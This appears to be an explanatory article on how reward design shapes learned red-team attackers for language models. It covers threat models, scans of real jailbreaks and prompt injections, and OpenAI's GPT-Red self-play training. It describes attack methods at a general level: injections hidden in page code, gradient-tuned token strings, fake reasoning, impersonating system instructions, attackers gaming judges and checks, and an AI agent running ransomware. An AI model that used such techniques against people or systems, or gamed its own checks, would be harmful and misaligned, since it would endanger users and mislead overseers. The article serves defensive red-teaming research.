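# Keeping automated red-team attackers realistic: how reward design decides which weaknesses they find

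## What are a learned attacker, its reward and a threat model?

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owners' behalf to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Red teaming of language models began with people writing attacks by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 such attacks, gathered at the AI company Anthropic. People are inventive, but they are slow and cost money, so developers also train models to attack. A learned attacker is a language model trained to write inputs that make another model, the target, misbehave.

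The reward is the number that an attacker is trained to increase. An attacker rewarded only for success tends to settle on a few tricks and repeat them, which researchers call mode collapse. An attacker with too much freedom finds attacks that no outsider could carry out. In both cases, the developer may end up fixing the wrong weaknesses.

### One training step

If the goal is to make a customer-service chatbot insult its customer, the attacker receives that goal as text and writes an attack. The target reads the attack and replies. A judge then scores the reply. The judge can be a classifier, a short program, or a third language model with a scoring guide. Finally, the training algorithm updates the attacker's weights to make attacks like the high-scoring ones more likely and attacks like the low-scoring ones less likely. This loop repeats thousands of times, usually over many goals. NIST,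 the US standards agency, lists this combination of attacker, target and judge in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2025). The attacker's developer only has to send the target text and read its replies, so the target's internals can stay hidden throughout.

Learned attackers differ mostly in how their attacks are scored. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) uses the simplest score, 1 for a success and 0 for anything else. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) uses a large model to write a marking guide for each goal. Output with no readable attack scores lowest, a well-formed attack that fails scores slightly higher, and a success scores much higher. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker hold a conversation with the target and scores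 every turn, so a message that draws a refusal scores almost nothing even if a later one works.

This setup depends on an accurate judge. If the judge mistakes a harmless reply for a harmful one, the attacker earns reward for causing the same mistake again. For this reason, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) checked all the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* by hand.

### Where the method came from

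The loop goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which came mainly from DeepMind. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. The attacker was also Gopher, and the judge was a smaller classifier for offensive language. Before training the attacker, the researchers prompted it for questions to ask someone and collected half a million different ones. About 3.7% drew an offensive reply, giving 18,444 failures without anyone writing the questions by hand. They then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, and in the least restrained version more than 40% of its questions drew offensive replies. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had found one kind of question that the chatbot handled badly and kept asking it.

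Perez and colleagues also compared their attacker with paid human adversaries. With a somewhat stronger restraint, the trained attacker's questions were about as difficult for the chatbot as the human ones, and about as varied. But about 36% of the human-written questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for the trained attackers and 2.3% for the untrained one. This difference is a fair reason to keep using human testers, and the paper presents its method as a complement to manual testing.

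Another automated approach searches for a single string instead of training an attacker. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) attach a short run of tokens to a forbidden request. They keep swapping tokens, guided by the target's gradients (internal signals that show which changes would help), until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Tuning a 20-token string takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each), according to Nasr and colleagues. The search also needs the model's weights, although strings tuned on open models sometimes worked on closed ones. With the 2023 models, they succeeded up to 84% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 2.1% of the time against Anthropic's Claude.

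A learned attacker must be trained first, but it can then write a new attack in ordinary sentences for a goal it has never met, and adapt if the target replies. These abilities don't always give it a clear advantage over gradient-based attacks. Against one defence that adds a protective prompt, Nasr and colleagues got a 98% attack success rate with reinforcement learning and 96% with gradients. They still call gradient methods unreliable for language models and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text.

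### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

This literature covers two kinds of attack, which differ in who controls the input. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its designers forbade. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim: someone else plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them when it reads that text while doing the user's task. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

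The terminology is not yet settled. NIST and *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) use "direct" prompt injection for a user's own message that tries to override the developer's instructions, and "indirect" for the planted kind. Here, "prompt injection" without an adjective means the planted kind.

The difference affects the design of the training loop. A jailbreaker writes the whole message, sees the reply and can try again. An injector's text appears in the middle of a task that someone else set, and the injector may never see what the model did with it. The judge for a jailbreak usually checks whether the reply is harmful, while the judge for an injection checks whether the agent took a particular action, such as sending a file to a stranger.

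### What training maximises

Most learned attackers fit one formula, which Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write out in full. Slightly simplified, training looks for the attacker that maximises the average of

R − β · KL + λ₁B₁ + λ₂B₂ + …

R is the judge's score for success. The B terms are optional, such as a bonus for an attack unlike earlier ones, and each λ sets how much its B term counts.

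KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the attacker has drifted from the model that training started from. It is the average, over the texts that the attacker writes, of the natural logarithm of the probability that the attacker now gives the text divided by the probability that the starting model gave it. The weight β sets how heavily drift is penalized. Suppose that β is 0.04 and a successful attack earns a reward of 1. If the attacker has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write a certain attack, the logarithm is 2.3 and the penalty is about 0.09. The attack would have to become about 70 billion times as likely before the penalty cancelled the whole reward, so a small β lets the attacker drift far from the starting model.

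Hong and colleagues say the penalty keeps the attacker's writing close to natural language rather than gibberish. Perez and colleagues added it to stop the attacker from converging on a single high-scoring output. Hong and colleagues found that a larger β does increase variety, but it also makes the attacks much less effective, because the penalty pulls the attacker towards a starting model that may not be good at red teaming.

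A score still has to become a change in weights. Much recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. Older methods trained a second model to predict how well an attempt ought to do. GRPO does without it and compares each attempt with others made for the same task:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

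Here r is the reward of one attempt, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. The result, A, is the attempt's advantage. A positive advantage makes the attempt more probable in future and a negative one makes it less so. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it, the model becomes more like the answers marked correct and less like the rest. (The KL penalty usually sits beside this calculation and not inside r, but it pulls in the same direction.)

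Tava uses groups of 16 attacks on one goal. If 4 of them succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success then gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. If only 1 attack succeeded, it would get about +3.87, and if 15 succeeded, each would get about +0.26. The method therefore reinforces a success much more strongly when successes are rare in its group.

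If all 16 attempts in a group succeed, every reward equals the mean, the standard deviation is zero, and the advantage formula becomes zero divided by zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero in that case, so the attacker learns nothing from the group. The same happens when all 16 fail, which is common early in training. At the start of Tava's runs, only 39% of groups provided any training signal. By the end, 89% did, and the median success rate in training had risen from about 4% to 40%. Graded rewards like NVIDIA's help because they can score some failures higher than others, even when every attempt in a group fails.

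The formula doesn't depend on how an attack works. If one of the 4 successes reuses an old trick and another uses a previously unknown technique, both get +1.73. A designer who prefers new techniques has to build that preference into r.

### Counting successes

Papers report their final results as an attack success rate, but they define it differently. Perez and colleagues count the share of all test questions that worked. Wallace and colleagues count the share of test scenarios in which at least one attack worked. Tava reports the rate of success on the first attempt and, separately, on at least one of eight attempts.

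An attacker's success rate per attempt can be far lower than its chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts. If each attempt has a 25% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 90%, so a report could accurately give either figure for the same attacker. Readers also need to know which judge scored the attempts. Padmakumar and colleagues train with one kind of judge and, for goals that the attacker never saw in training, test with another. This guards against an attacker that has only learned to exploit the training judge's mistakes.

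### Whom the attacker stands in for

A threat model describes an adversary's goals, knowledge, access and resources. NIST sorts the goals into four kinds: making a system unavailable, making it do its job wrongly, extracting private information, and misusing it for something its owner forbids. Knowledge ranges from "white box", where the adversary has the model's weights, to "black box", where it knows almost nothing about the model. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box adversaries further by whether they see the model's probabilities for each word or only its final text. Access differs mainly in whether the adversary can send the model messages or change material that the model will read.

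Researchers disagree most about the attacker's budget. Nasr and colleagues deliberately give the attacker plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they think a defence doesn't work if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) assumes a competent cybercrime group that is short of money and staff time. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) counts the computation each attack uses and accepts only attacks whose wording is statistically close to natural text.

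Here is a threat model for one case, a stranger who can edit a single web page that somebody's AI agent will read.

| Part | The stranger with one web page |
|---|---|
| Goal | The agent sends the user's private data to an address that the stranger controls. |
| Knowledge | Which agents are popular, and roughly why people visit this page. Not the agent's weights, its developer's instructions or the user's exact request. |
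| Access | The words on that page. Not the search tool that fetched it, the user's messages or the user's files. The stranger can open an account with the same agent and rehearse. |
| Budget | A few evenings and the price of a subscription: hundreds of rehearsals, perhaps, but not hundreds of thousands. |

The knowledge row rules out an attack that quotes the user's private message back to the agent, and the access row rules out one that changes the format of the search results. Wallace and colleagues likewise let the attacker control a page but not the search tool. The budget row rules out less than it seems to, because a stranger with a decent computer could tune an attack on an open model at home and hope that it also works on the agent.

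### Possible and likely

People who call an attack "realistic" may mean that a real adversary could carry it out, or that real adversaries do, or at least would bother to. An attack can easily be realistic in the first sense but not the second. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" attacks on machine learning and found some that academics had run against production systems, where it was unclear who else would want to. The cybercrime group described above has good reason to prefer cheap attacks that hit many victims over a clever one that hits a single person, even when the clever one would work.

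According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), researchers often test network intrusion detection software with gradient attacks, though outsiders don't have access to the gradients. The paper also cites a finding by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence that any real intruder has used such attacks. Simple changes made without access to the gradients are the more practical threat.

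A developer can check the first kind of realism with rules, such as one that tests whether the attack altered anything besides the page. Checking the second kind requires evidence about what real adversaries do. That evidence goes out of date, because an attack that takes too much effort this year may be easy next year.

### What a designer can reward

That leaves a designer with four properties to reward: success, realism, stealth and diversity. Success is the R in the formula. Realism can be a hard rule that gives impossible attacks no reward, or a bonus for attacks that resemble what real adversaries write. Stealth is how hard an attack is to notice, which depends on who is looking, since a sentence that gets past a software filter may look bizarre to a human reader. A single attack can't be diverse, so the reward for diversity has to depend on other attacks, either in the same group or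 from earlier in training, and the training loop has to keep a record of them.

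## What do real attackers do, and how closely should a test follow them?

Most evidence about real attackers comes from logs of people's conversations with chatbots, which contain jailbreaks, and archives of the public web, which contain prompt injections. The attacks researchers have found there are mostly simple. People disagree about whether developers should therefore concentrate on simple attacks, and the answer depends partly on how much the logs and archives miss.

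### Jailbreaks in chat logs

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) gathered 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets for *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. About 90% came from two large collections of general chatbot use. The rest included conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their wildest ChatGPT conversations, and from two red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON. The researchers then sampled 103,981 conversations and measured the users' messages in 12 ways, such as length, variety of vocabulary, how much the text can be compressed, and how predictable it is to a small language model.

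The study compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary chat using Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random item from one group scores higher than a random item from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. At zero, neither group tends to score higher, and the study treats values within 0.15 of zero as negligible. Only 3 of the 36 comparisons fell outside that range, and the average was 0.016. The largest difference was 0.20, for length, so in random pairs with one message from each group, the longer message came from the same group about 60% of the time. The two DEF CON events differed from each other by more than 0.20.

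The complexity of users' messages also stayed about the same over time in WildChat, the largest dataset with dates. The chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023, which Creo and colleagues attribute to updates to OpenAI's models. They conclude that people who write jailbreaks are stuck at a certain level of complexity, and that developers don't face an endless arms race with them.

The study's main weakness is its definition of a jailbreak. Because users' intentions are hard to measure in old logs, the study counted a conversation as an attempt if a classifier rated the user's side as toxic, and as a success if the reply was toxic too. About 5% of the conversations counted as attempts, and a third of those were successes. By this definition, a user who swears at a chatbot and gets a polite answer has attempted a jailbreak and failed, while one who politely tricks it into giving dangerous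 instructions may count as having an ordinary conversation. Skilled jailbreakers have good reason to avoid toxic language, so some of the most complex jailbreaks could be in the comparison group. The study also measured only the text, not the work behind it, and a short, plain sentence can take weeks to find. The study is good evidence that hostile messages are no more complex than friendly ones, but weaker evidence about jailbreaks.

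### Prompt injections on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, most of them variations on telling a model to disregard its instructions, and looked for them on every page. Many of the 27,860 matches were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection, and they kept 12,075 after checking. They added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387.

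On this evidence, injections are rare. The 12,075 injections found in Common Crawl were on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000, and on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) searched.

The injections are also repetitive. Grouping those that differ by only a few words gives 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95% of all the injections. The most common one, with 3,504 copies, is a request for the model to produce random numbers. But a template with many copies doesn't necessarily have many people behind it. One has 1,463 copies on two hosts, while another has 1,023 copies on 1,018 hosts. If a developer weights a test by the number of copies, the weights will mostly reflect the size of a few websites.

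About 70% of the injections are in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code or the technical headers that a server sends along with the page. Most of the others are hidden too, for example by making the text the same colour as the background. Of 4,608 injections in the body of a page, the authors could confirm only 236 that a visitor would see. (About a third had disappeared by the time they checked.)

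The paper also sorts the injections by apparent purpose. Some have more than one purpose, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Revealing that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
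| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |

The word "attacker" doesn't fit many of these people well. In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 81% of the injections on their own sites, many apparently to keep AI companies from copying their pages. Hardly any came from the adversary researchers usually imagine, a stranger who wants an agent to hand over the user's private data. Of the 13 injections that tried to steal anything, 9 sought only the system's hidden instructions.

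Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections work. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, giving each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small open models did worst, following 8% of injections when they received the page as plain text, because plain text removes the signs that a sentence was hidden. Closed models such as OpenAI's followed 0.6% across all formats. When the models received the server's full response, 26% of trials ended in an error because the text was too long for some models to read, so some of the low rates don't reflect resistance. The trials involved no tools, so they don't measure how often an agent would go on to do something harmful.

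Google (2026) searched several editions of the same archive in a similar way. Its researchers looked for known phrases, had Google's Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and then checked the results by hand. They found pranks, businesses promoting themselves, site owners trying to add context to AI summaries, and a trap that sends AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were crude and mostly looked like experiments or pranks. Google found no significant number of attacks using the more advanced data-stealing prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

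Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It's also unclear how many people were responsible. The figure is a reason to repeat the scan, but it is hard to base a forecast on it.

The most elaborate real example comes from *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam page selling "military glasses", with hidden text meant to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve the page. The page contained 24 separate attempts at this, so one might still get through if a filter caught the other 23. Some were invisible to people, some were encoded, some were split into pieces, and some repeated the instruction in other languages. The scammer had labelled the attempts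 by method in the page's code.

Unit 42 describes 12 other cases. Several were attempts to get money. One attacker tried to make an agent send $5,000 to the page owner's account, and others tried to make agents buy running shoes, donate, or subscribe to a paid plan. Another case promoted a fake version of a betting site. One personal site included text for hiring software that described the site's owner as extremely qualified. The team rated each case by the harm it would do if it worked, not by how likely it was to work, so a single hidden line instructing an agent to delete its database counts as "critical". The team knew of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one on the ad reviewers had succeeded against a system in use.

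Unit 42 classed 85% of its detections as social engineering, meaning that the text claims some authority or a good reason for the request. Only a few percent used disguises such as split or garbled text. It found 38% of injections in plain view, whereas Khodayari and colleagues could confirm very few visible ones. The two teams collected pages differently and counted different things, and Unit 42 publishes percentages without the number of pages behind them. Unit 42 also belongs to a company that sells protection against these attacks, which is a reason for caution about its claim that criminals are "actively" weaponising them. But the scam page is real, and it is a better model of a motivated attacker than the requests for random numbers are.

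### What the scans and logs miss

Searching for known phrases can miss attacks that are worded differently. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found openly tell the model to abandon its task, and that subtle persuasion is rare, but they had searched for phrases that give this kind of instruction. A fake product review that steers a shopping agent towards one seller might not match any of those phrases. They call their count a lower bound and say it also leaves out injections in images, in other languages, in disguised text and on pages behind a login. A site can also show the injection only to AI agents and give an archive's crawler a harmless page. A skilled attacker would have good reason to do that, so scans of archives probably miss skilled attackers more often than careless ones.

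Chat logs have a similar gap, because someone with a valuable jailbreak has little reason to type it into a service whose logs become public. Competitions that pay people to attack models bring out some of this hidden skill, but they can't show which attacks people use privately.

Successful attacks can also go unnoticed. The web scans collected the injections but did not record how agents responded to them. If a page gets an agent to recommend the wrong shop, the user sees only a recommendation. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed success, but there could still have been many.

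Some capable people also haven't yet had a reason to try. Google notes that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that until recently even a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. A thief gains little from hijacking an assistant that can only write summaries, but giving that assistant access to a bank account will attract people who don't appear in any scan from 2025.

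### Likely attacks or the worst case?

The argument for basing tests on observed attacks is that developers can't fix every weakness, and time spent on an attack nobody will attempt is time not spent on one that people attempt every day. Real attackers also reuse each other's work, or at least their own. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates cover 95% of the injections in their data, and they argue that defending against those templates would have an outsized effect. Creo and colleagues similarly want developers to aim for a stable defence against jailbreaks written by people rather than prepare for endless escalation. They also worry that academic research may be the only source of new and complex jailbreaks. If they are right, a researcher who publishes a worst-case attack could be giving it to people who would never have found it.

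One objection to building a test from common attacks is that they already fail most of the time. Such a test couldn't show which model has the better defences, because a model that follows 0.6% of observed injections would do very well on it, and so would most of its competitors. Blocking the 54 templates wouldn't protect a model for long, because rewording a sentence takes an attacker almost no effort.

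Supporters of worst-case testing also argue that attackers respond to the defence, which is the reasoning behind *The Attacker Moves Second*. The same reasoning applies to records of attacks, because any record describes what people did to older systems with less power and different protections. The chat logs are mostly from 2023 and 2024, and Khodayari's pages are from October 2025. By the time an attack is common enough to show up in a scan, it may already have done much of its damage.

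Testing for the worst case gives a developer no clear point at which to stop, because a strong enough search will find failures in any current model. A long list of failures also doesn't show which to fix first. And known attacks don't always spread. The data-stealing prompts from 2025 were public, but Google still didn't find them in significant numbers in early 2026.

### Expected harm

Some arithmetic helps to show what the two sides disagree about. The expected harm from an attack is

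expected harm = attempts × success rate × damage per success

In an invented example, people try a crude trick 10,000 times in one year. It works 0.1% of the time and does 1 unit of damage each time it works, so its expected harm is 10 units. Only two people attempt a more skilled attack that year, but it works 90% of the time and does 20 units of damage, so its expected harm is 36 units. A test based on the most common attacks would include the crude trick and probably leave out the skilled attack, which does more harm.

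| | Attempts | Success rate | Damage | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude trick | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| Skilled attack, known to a few people | 2 | 90% | 20 | 36 |
| Skilled attack after publication | 500 | 50% | 20 | 5,000 |
| Skilled attack after publication and a fix | 500 | 0.1% | 20 | 10 |

Now suppose someone publishes the skilled attack and 500 people copy it. They are less skilled than the inventors, so it works only half the time, but the expected harm rises to 5,000. If the developer then fixes the weakness and the success rate falls to 0.1%, the expected harm drops to 10, the same as for the crude trick. Once a weakness is known, an attack can move far up the ranking or back down, depending on whether the copiers or the developer act first.

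This favours looking for rare attacks early. Even a 1% chance that someone publishes the attack during the year adds about 50 to its expected harm, which is more than the original 36. (That assumes the developer is slow to fix it.)

However, this ranking depends on how often the skilled attack happens. If it happens once every two years instead of twice a year, its expected harm is 9 and the crude trick is the worse problem. Scans and chat logs are least reliable for estimating how often this kind of attack happens, so people on either side of the dispute can choose a plausible number that supports their position.

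The time a fix takes matters too. If the crude trick takes one day to fix and the skilled attack takes ten, the developer removes 10 units of harm per day of work on the crude trick and 3.6 on the skilled attack. It makes sense to start with the crude trick, even though it does less harm in total.

All of this suggests using a fixed list to test for observed attacks and a trained attacker to find new ones. Rerunning the list takes little compute, so a developer can do it before every release to catch a model that has become weaker against those attacks. Training an attacker takes much more compute, which would be wasted on rediscovering the list. Records of real attacks can still help developers choose the attacker's goals. Unit 42's cases, for instance, suggest fraud, unauthorised payments and fake endorsements. Adaptive stress testing, a method from aviation safety, offers another compromise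 by searching for the most likely ways a system could fail.

### Attacks made with AI

The number of attempts in the formula depends on the resources each attempt takes, and AI is greatly reducing those resources for some kinds of attack. The best recent evidence comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has seen a "marked" increase in AI-assisted attacks across many sectors, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). These are attacks on ordinary computer systems, not on AI models.

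*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers use software, originally built for red teaming, to run AI agents through the steps of a break-in. The agents use cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The software works faster than human attackers, searches more thoroughly, learns at once from its failures and costs little to run. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that none of the weaknesses it exploits are new, and that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. The software is also noisy and so easy to detect, although the agency warns that future versions may be stealthier.

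*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (Axios, 2026) reports that in one ransomware attack from the summer, known as JadePuffer, an AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. A security specialist told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills could run a similar operation. But the agent may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, and it encrypted the victim's data irrecoverably, which leaves the victim little reason to pay.

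Machine-made attacks are becoming realistic because real criminals now use them. So far, their strength is speed and persistence rather than invention. They exploit familiar weaknesses, which partly supports the people who want tests to follow observed attacks. An automated attacker that tries the same few things thousands of times behaves much like the tools criminals use, so repetition alone doesn't make it unrealistic. Its realism depends on whether a real adversary would also find those few tricks.

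The same reports show how far public reporting can lag behind attacks. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts still hadn't seen attackers exploiting more flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise that had begun in September. Attacks had apparently been rising for weeks before public reports reflected it, even though governments and companies have spent decades building ways to detect them. Nobody watches for prompt injection nearly as closely, so the delay there is probably longer.

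The attacker's budget is the part of a threat model that goes out of date fastest. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to leave attackers' goals largely unchanged but make attackers faster, more efficient and able to work on a larger scale. A developer could once assume that a lone attacker might rehearse an injection a few hundred times, but that limit is too low if an agent can rehearse overnight.

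There is still little direct evidence of people using such tools against AI models. Google found one long, intricate injection that seemed to come from an automated tool for promoting websites, and expects attackers to automate more of this work. The security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Khodayari and colleagues found similar repetition but no evidence of coordination, and people copying text from one another would produce the same pattern.

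## How is a learned attacker held to the powers of a real adversary?

A developer can stop a learned attacker from doing things that no outsider could do, even without being able to tell from records of past attacks what an adversary might do next. The main tool is a hard limit, which is a rule that makes an attack invalid however well it works.

If a developer instead subtracts a penalty for breaking the rules, cheating can still get more reward than following them. Suppose a success gets a reward of 1 and the penalty for cheating is 0.3. An attack that always works by cheating then gets 0.7, while an attack that follows the rules and works a tenth of the time gets 0.1 on average, so training pushes the attacker towards cheating. If invalid attacks get no reward, cheating gets no more than failing does.

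The most detailed public example is GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-Red's training the largest documented training run for safety.

### What GPT-Red may change

For a planted injection, GPT-Red may change one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. A tool response is the text an agent gets back when it uses a tool, such as a search result or the body of an email. If the agent is making slides, the attacker might alter a market report the agent has downloaded. The attacker may not edit the user's AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that a coding agent is supposed to obey.

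The training program enforces most limits on the attacker by choosing the place for the attack in advance and inserting the attacker's text there, so the attacker can't write anywhere else. Other limits have to be checked afterwards. For example, the text may have to match the tool's usual output format or stay under a certain length. OpenAI uses ordinary programs for some of these checks and language models for others. When the attacker replaces an image, the new image must keep the facts that the user's task requires. Otherwise, the agent might fail only because that information was missing.

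An attack that fails a check gets a reward of zero. Suppose that in GRPO, the group-based training method described earlier, 8 of 16 attempts make the target misbehave, but 4 of those 8 break a rule. Without the check, all 8 would get an advantage of +1. With it, the 4 successes that followed the rules get +1.73, and the 4 that broke one get −0.58, the same as ordinary failures. The attacker therefore learns to avoid breaking the rules and learns more from each legitimate success.

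In a jailbreak, the attacker writes the user's side of the conversation, so restricting it to a fixed slot does little to restrain it. OpenAI scores the target's reply by how close it comes to a maximally harmful answer and adds two filters. The first rejects messages that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the reply might look very harmful but would teach the user nothing new. The second rejects conversations that don't resemble what a plausible user would write.

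The plausibility filter is stricter than a limit on access, because it also excludes strange text that a real user could type. The token strings that Zou and colleagues tuned in 2023 don't look like plausible conversation, yet anyone could paste them into a chatbot. A developer who uses this filter needs a separate test for odd-looking jailbreaks.

### How checks can fail

An attacker can't write outside a fixed slot, but it might fool a language model that checks its work. Wallace and colleagues inspected their checks and found them highly effective, but don't report an error rate.

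The rate at which the checker wrongly passes invalid attacks matters more as the target improves, so a checker that was good enough at the start of training may not be by the end. Suppose the checker passes 1 invalid attack in 1,000, and every one it passes works. Invalid attacks then succeed 0.1% of the time. If 10% of valid attacks work, the attacker gains little by cheating. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, the kind that a user types. Against a target that strong, invalid attacks would succeed twice as often as valid ones.

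An attack can also obey every access rule and still reveal no real weakness. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the developer's instructions forbid emojis, symbols and pictograms. An attacker asked the target to reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit this kind of ambiguity. The attack is realistic because any user could send such a message, but the fault lies in the grader or the instructions. Training the target to resist such requests could make it worse at replying in Chinese.

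### The self-play loop

OpenAI trains GPT-Red by self-play, which means that the attacker and its targets learn at the same time by competing. Most of the tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training, where models learn to browse the web, write code or handle email. One round goes like this:

1. The training program picks a task, such as researching a question on the web, and a target to carry it out.
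2. It picks a place for the attack and a goal, such as getting the target to send a secret key to an outside address. It gives the attacker the information it needs, typically the user's latest message and the original text at that place.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the target, reads the result and revises. It can also write code to produce and test many variations at once. Training ignores these practice runs.
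4. The attacker submits a final version. If the version is invalid, it earns zero.
5. The program inserts a valid attack into the task, and the target carries on from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the target does what the attack wanted. The target earns a reward for resisting and for finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The target must finish the user's task because otherwise it could become very safe by doing nothing. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 for needless refusals and loss of ability, and reports that its normal capabilities were unaffected.

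Practice in step 3 makes a large difference even without training. OpenAI gave an ordinary model, acting as the attacker, a fixed number of queries to the target. The model broke more test cases when it used the queries one after another, learning from each, than when it made the same number of independent attempts. The gap grew with the number of queries.

Wallace and colleagues also studied the loop in smaller experiments, where a message tries to override higher-priority instructions. The attacker's success rate rose as it found an approach, fell as the target learned to resist, and rose again with the next approach. Early attacks mostly posed as new system instructions. Later ones included fake reasoning, text written to look like the target's own thoughts so that the target acts as if it had reached the conclusion itself.

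Targets trained by self-play became robust faster than targets trained against a fixed attacker and ended up more robust, even when the fixed attacker could practise on the target. Later versions of the self-play attacker were better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the target, so the attacker doesn't seem to have lost old skills as it learned new ones.

### One target or many

The validity rules remove impossible attacks but don't make the remaining ones varied. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, self-play against a single target often ended in mode collapse. An attacker with only one opponent can keep earning rewards with the same trick (the next section explains the causes).

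Adding targets with different strengths changed what the attacker had to learn. OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed models, then took the attacks that had worked on each model and tried them on the other eight. Some failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to probe each model and write attacks suited to its weaknesses.

This is indirect evidence of variety, because two attacks could use the same technique with different wording and still fail on each other's targets. Wallace and colleagues also say that GPT-Red's attacks are very diverse, even within one task, but they judged this by reading the attacks, not by measuring diversity.

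OpenAI also tried attacker-only training, in which the target doesn't learn. These attackers were strong against the target they had trained on but weaker against others, and they were more likely to collapse into a few strategies. The paper reports this in a few sentences, without figures.

These results suggest that the number of targets matters at least as much as whether the targets learn. One learning target still often led to collapse, while nine fixed targets produced specialised attacks. But the experiments differed in other ways, and OpenAI didn't publish a direct comparison between many fixed targets and one that learns.

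### Results against people and live systems

The best-known result is from a comparison of GPT-Red with people who took part in the 2025 indirect prompt injection challenge, a large public competition. OpenAI rebuilt the challenge internally, removed the human attacks and asked GPT-Red to write its own. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

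GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without trying it on the target. It did much better when it could practise on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still. So some of GPT-Red's lead over the humans comes from practice that any good model could use, and its training adds to that lead.

Wallace and colleagues warn that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never comes up with. The challenge set the scenarios and goals in advance, so it couldn't test this ability in GPT-Red.

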